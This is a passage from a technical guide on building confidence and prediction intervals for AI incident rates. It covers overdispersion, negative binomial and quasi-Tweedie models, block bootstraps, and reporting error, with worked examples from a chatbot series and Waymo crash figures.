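The method works poorly when there are few windows. The t quantile is 3.2 for four windows, 4.3 for three and 12.7 for two, so an interval based on two yearly totals is usually too wide to be useful. A short series can also give a D below 1 by chance, in which case the analyst should use 1 unless there is a good reason to expect unusually regular incidents.

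### When the variance model matters

The negative binomial is a full probability distribution, so an analyst can fit it by maximum likelihood and calculate the probability of any count. It comes in two forms:

- **Linear:** variance = D × mean. This suits incidents that become more common because clusters become more numerous.
- **Quadratic:** variance = mean + Ω × mean², where Ω is the heterogeneity coefficient. This suits an underlying rate that varies by the same percentage at every size.

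With a constant mean, the data cannot distinguish a linear variance form from a quadratic one. Matching the quadratic form to the observed variance gives Ω = (3.27 − 1)/2 ≈ 1.14, and maximum likelihood gives 1.09. The negative binomial interval in the table is a little narrower than the quasi-Poisson one mainly because standard software uses a critical value of 1.96 and treats Ω as known.

The quasi-Tweedie model assumes Taylor's law, with variance = φ × mean^p, where p is the Taylor exponent b and φ is the constant a. Every value of p gives the same interval for this series, because φ is estimated to make the variance 6.5 at a mean of 2.

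The models disagree about busier months. Suppose the chatbot's expected count rises to 8:

| Model | Variance at a mean of 2 | Variance at a mean of 8 | D at a mean of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Poisson or linear negative binomial | 6.5 | 3.27 × 8 = 26 | 3.3 |
| Quasi-Tweedie with p = 1.5 | 6.5 | 2.31 × 8^1.5 = 52 | 6.5 |
| Quadratic negative binomial | 6.5 | 8 + 1.14 × 8² = 81 | 10.1 |

The twelve counts give no reason to prefer one row over another. An analyst who expects growth should use evidence from other periods or systems to choose a row, or report the range if no such evidence exists.

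The variance model can also change the estimated rate when exposure varies. Suppose a system has 2 incidents in a month with 1 million conversations and 36 in a month with 9 million. The quasi-Poisson method weights months by exposure and gives 38/10 = 3.8 incidents per million. The quadratic model gives less weight to each conversation in the busy month because they all share that month's unusual conditions. With Ω = 1, it gives about 3.1 incidents per million.

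For disease reports, Enki and colleagues fit the quasi-Tweedie model in two stages. They first estimate p from the means and variances of successive half-years, then hold it fixed while they fit the expected counts. If the data are too sparse, or the estimate of p is below 1, they set p to 1, which makes the model quasi-Poisson. Most categories of AI incident are sparse enough that p would have to be set to 1. The quasi-Tweedie model also doesn't specify a probability distribution, so a prediction interval requires a further assumption.

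### Rates that persist for months

The methods so far assume that the months are independent. If a high rate in one month tends to continue into the next, D calculated from monthly counts is too small for the yearly total. A block bootstrap is meant to preserve this persistence. The analyst cuts the series into blocks of consecutive months, draws blocks at random with replacement until they fill a year, and calculates the mean. After thousands of repeats, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

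In the chatbot series, the three-month totals are 3, 7, 4 and 10. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to draw four blocks, few enough to list without simulation. The middle 95% of the yearly totals run from 14 to 34, or 1.2 to 2.8 a month. This interval is slightly narrower than the exact Poisson interval, even though the monthly counts are clearly overdispersed.

With so few blocks, the bootstrap is unreliable. It can only reuse the four totals it has, and it underestimates their variance by a quarter on average. A safer option is to calculate D from the block totals and use the quasi-Poisson formula. The four totals have a variance of 10 and a mean of 6, so D is 1.67. The t quantile for four blocks is 3.18, which gives

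e^(3.18 × √(1.67/24)) ≈ 2.31,

and an interval from 0.9 to 4.6. The smaller D and the larger t quantile nearly cancel. A block bootstrap becomes reasonable with perhaps 20 or more blocks, each longer than a typical change in the rate. For three-month blocks, that means at least five years of data without an unmodelled trend.

### A driverless-car crash rate

As a real example, Waymo's city figures through June 2026 imply 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. In the table, the rows for D = 1.5 and D = 2 use the log-scale formula with 1.96, because D is assumed in those rows instead of estimated.

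| D | Calculation | 95% interval per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact Poisson limits of 157 and 212 crashes | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × √(1.5/183)) = 1.19 | 0.56 to 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.67 divided and multiplied by e^(1.96 × √(2/183)) = 1.23 | 0.55 to 0.83 |

A D of about 1.5 is plausible. Testing the five cities' counts against a single shared rate per mile gives a chi-squared statistic of about 6.2 on 4 degrees of freedom, or a D of 1.55. But this is weak evidence, since Poisson counts with a shared rate would vary at least that much 18% of the time. This estimate of D also measures differences between cities, some of which may be permanent, rather than variation over time.

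The choice of interval hardly matters for Waymo's comparison with human drivers, because D would have to exceed 140 before the interval reached the benchmark of 3.77. The benchmark is also uncertain. Waymo raises it to allow for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and acknowledges that a confidence interval for this adjustment is not straightforward to compute. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6, which is still more than three times the top of the widest interval.

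This calculation is possible for few other operators' rates. According to IIHS, a US road-safety institute, other companies with highly automated vehicles publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to.

### Few incidents, or none

When there are no incidents, the quasi-Poisson method gives no interval, because the variance and mean are both zero and D is 0/0. The exact Poisson interval is still defined, from 0 to 3.69, but its upper limit can be far below the long-run mean.

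Suppose incidents come in clusters of four. A year without incidents is a year without clusters, so the upper limit is 3.69 clusters, or 14.8 incidents. If instead the rate varies from year to year with a gamma distribution, the probability of a year with no incidents is (1 + Ω × mean)^(−1/Ω). Setting this to 2.5%, or 1/40, gives

upper limit = (40^Ω − 1)/Ω.

After a year with no incidents, the upper limit is 6.1 for Ω = 0.25, 10.6 for Ω = 0.5 and 39 for Ω = 1. Such a year is therefore weak evidence that a system with an erratic rate is safe in the long run. The value of D or Ω has to come from outside the series.

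For a small count above zero, an analyst can approximate the interval by treating c incidents with dispersion ratio D as c/D independent clusters of size D, calculating the exact Poisson interval for c/D, and multiplying its limits by D. For example, Waymo's figures imply three crashes with serious injuries or deaths. If D = 2, the effective count is 1.5, and its exact Poisson limits are 0.11 and 6.4. Doubling these and dividing by the mileage gives 0.001 to 0.047 crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. Without the adjustment for dispersion, the exact Poisson upper limit is 0.032.

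If several systems have a similar D, an analyst can pool their data to estimate it while keeping a separate mean for each system. Ten chatbots with twelve months of data each provide 110 degrees of freedom for estimating D, compared with 11 for a single chatbot.

One can also pool the rates themselves. Insurers do this with credibility weighting, which averages a system's own rate with that of its group. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies the idea to driverless-car insurance, using Waymo's mileage as the exposure. If rates within the group follow a gamma distribution with heterogeneity coefficient Ω, then

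weight on the system's own rate = Ω × expected count / (1 + Ω × expected count).

For example, Waymo's Atlanta service had about 7 injury-causing crashes in 8.6 million miles, a rate of 0.81 per million with an exact interval from 0.33 to 1.67. At the company's overall rate, the expected number is 5.8. The differences between the five cities suggest an Ω of about 0.017, which gives Atlanta's own rate a weight of 9% in the pooled estimate. That estimate is 0.69 per million, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.86.

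That precision is misleading, because five cities are too few to estimate Ω well. With an Ω of 0.1, Atlanta's interval would be 0.42 to 1.11. Pooling can also hide an unusually dangerous system, because it pulls the system's estimated rate towards the group average until the system has had enough incidents to outweigh that average. Pooling is hardest to justify for a new kind of AI product that has no obvious comparison group.

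### Predicting the next count

All the intervals above are for a mean. In a prediction interval for the next count, the shape of the distribution matters more.

A symmetric interval for the chatbot's next month would include negative incident counts, so it is better to use the quantiles of a distribution. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 gives an interval of 0 to 5, but two of the twelve observed months had more than 5 incidents. A negative binomial distribution with the same mean and a D of 3.27 gives 0 to 9. This interval is still too narrow because it treats the mean as known. If the long-run mean were 4.5, the upper end of the quasi-Poisson interval, the upper limit for the next month would be 14.

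For next year's total, both years vary, so the variance on the log scale doubles:

e^(2.20 × √(2 × 3.27/24)) ≈ 3.2.

Dividing and multiplying 24 by this factor gives a rough interval of 8 to 76 incidents, compared with an exact Poisson interval of 15 to 36 for the yearly mean. A prediction this wide is not very useful, but one year of such erratic counts doesn't justify a narrower one.

Waymo's updates provide a real test. Waymo's figures through March 2026 imply 156 injury-causing crashes in 220.6 million miles. At that rate, the next 50.7 million miles would produce 35.9 crashes. The variance for predicting that count is

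D × 35.9 × (1 + 50.7/220.6) = 44 × D,

where the second term in the brackets comes from the error in the estimated rate. The 95% prediction interval is 23 to 49 crashes with D = 1 and 17 to 54 with D = 2. Comparing the March and June figures gives an actual increase of 27, which is inside both. (Any revisions to earlier crashes would also affect this difference.) One successful prediction cannot show which value of D is better.

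In work on disease surveillance, Enki and colleagues compared upper prediction limits from a normal approximation with those from a negative binomial. The limits were very close when both assumed that variance was proportional to the mean, so the choice of distribution mattered much less than a high exponent did. Their alarm also leaves out the latest six months when it estimates the expected count, so that an ongoing outbreak does not raise the threshold. AI incident counts need the same precaution because their latest months are incomplete.

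#### How much can three years of testing establish?

A 2025 project forecast yearly totals in the AI Incident Database using a Poisson regression with 90% prediction intervals. To test the method, the forecasters predicted the totals for 2022, 2023 and 2024, using only data from earlier years each time. The forecasts were 91, 120 and 204, and the actual totals were 98, 149 and 215. The forecasters then adjusted a setting that controls the intervals' width. The intervals missed the 2023 total when the setting was about 0.60 but contained all three totals at 0.686, and the forecasters described the intervals at 0.686 as well calibrated and slightly conservative.

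Three successes out of three would be weak evidence even without the adjustment. Intervals with a true coverage of 70% would contain all three independent totals 34% of the time (0.7³). Choosing the width after seeing the results weakens the evidence further, because a wide enough interval will always contain all three.

Suppose an analyst tunes the interval to be just wide enough to contain the largest of three past forecast errors. In the best case, the errors for different years are equally likely to come in any order of size. The next error then has a 1/4 chance of being the largest of the four, so the interval contains the next total only 75% of the time. Reaching 90% this way would take nine past errors, and reaching 95% would take 19, which is more years than most AI products have existed.

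The interval for 2030 is even less certain. It runs from about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, or average growth of 33% to 53% a year from the project's forecast of 302 for 2025. Stanford HAI's figures show growth of 55% in 2025 alone. One year of growth above that range does not refute a five-year average, but the tests covered only forecasts one year ahead, so they provided no evidence about errors that accumulate over five years.

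### Adding reporting error

To turn an interval for the rate of database entries into one for the rate of harm, the analyst has to estimate what share of harms the database records, and that estimate may be wrong by a large factor.

Mengesha and colleagues express this with an uncertainty factor u. If the best estimate of a quantity is X, they give it a log-normal distribution whose middle 95% runs from X/u to X × u. The standard deviation of its logarithm is then

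σ = ln(u)/1.96.

For u = 2, σ is 0.354. Choosing u is a judgement about the quality of the evidence, as no formula is given. The chatbot self-harm estimates used a factor of 2 for the number of harmful conversations and 1.5 for exposure.

If reporting error is independent of the variation in the count, the variances add on the log scale:

total variance = 1/c + (D − 1)/c + σ².

The terms come from Poisson variation, overdispersion and reporting error. With u = 2, σ² is about 1/8, so reporting error outweighs overdispersion when

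c > 8 × (D − 1).

This takes more than 8 incidents when D = 2 and more than 24 when D = 4. Counting more incidents reduces the first two terms but leaves reporting error unchanged. For a large count, better evidence about the recorded share may therefore be more useful than a better estimate of D.

The chatbot series has 24 incidents, above the threshold of about 18. Suppose the database records about 10% of harms, and that this share is uncertain by a factor of 2. Two recorded incidents a month then give an estimated 2/0.1 = 20 harms a month. The log-scale margins are 0.813 for the count and ln(2) = 0.693 for reporting, which combine to √(0.813² + 0.693²) ≈ 1.07. Dividing and multiplying 20 by e^1.07 gives an interval of about 7 to 58 harms a month. Without the reporting uncertainty, it would be 9 to 45.

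Error in exposure can also be the largest source of uncertainty. Mengesha and colleagues compared reported US driverless-car crashes in 2024 (537) and 2025 (1,021). They estimated that mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per mile fell to 0.58 times the 2024 rate. The 2025 mileage depends on Waymo's share of the industry, for which they averaged estimates of 49% and 68%. Using only one of these estimates would give roughly 234 million or 137 million miles. They chose uncertainty factors of 1.1 for the crashes and 1.5 for the mileage.

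| Sources of error included | 95% interval for the 2025 rate as a multiple of the 2024 rate |
|---|---|
| Poisson variation | 0.52 to 0.64 |
| Overdispersion with D = 4 | 0.47 to 0.71 |
| Uncertainty factors of 1.1 and 1.5 | 0.32 to 1.04 |

D would have to be about 32 to widen the interval as much as the uncertainty factors do. With those factors, the interval just includes 1, the value for no change. The paper's own method gives a 91% probability that exposure rose while harm per mile fell.

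This treatment may be too cautious for comparisons over time, because an error that affects both years equally cancels in the ratio. If a database recorded 10% of harms in both years, an analyst could compare the years without knowing that share. Mengesha and colleagues point out this advantage of trends, but their simulation draws the errors for the two years independently.

A log-normal factor is also symmetric on the log scale, but some errors have a known direction. For example, Abraham and colleagues calculated a self-driving incident rate from California's mileage but counted incidents from elsewhere, which biases the rate upwards. The analyst should correct this bias before widening the interval.

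When there is no basis for a probability distribution, simple bounds represent the uncertainty more accurately. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends bounds that widen with the share of unreported incidents when comparing harm at different levels of automation. The same approach works for a rate. If the database records between 5% and 20% of the chatbot's harms, the lower limit is 0.9/0.2 ≈ 4 a month and the upper limit is 4.5/0.05 = 90. This range is wider than 7 to 58 because it does not assume that values near 10% are more likely.

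### Choosing an interval

The thresholds below are rough guides.

1. Choose the target. For the underlying rate in the observed period, use the exact Poisson interval, as long as incidents do not cluster. For the long-run mean, continue to step 2. For the next count, follow the same steps but use a prediction interval.
2. Merge duplicate entries, leave out incomplete recent windows, adjust for exposure and model any trend.
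3. With at least 12 windows and 20 incidents, estimate D and use the quasi-Poisson interval on the log scale with a t quantile. Do not let D fall below 1.
4. If high or low rates seem to last, calculate D from longer blocks. Use a block bootstrap only with about 20 blocks or more.
5. With fewer windows or incidents, take D from comparable systems. If there are none, show the interval for several values, such as 1, 2 and 4. With no incidents, report an upper limit for each value.
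6. If the claim is about harm and not database entries, add an uncertainty factor or bounds for reporting, and a factor for exposure if it is an estimate.
7. Publish the count, the exposure, the window length, D and any uncertainty factor next to the interval, so that readers can recalculate it with their own assumptions.
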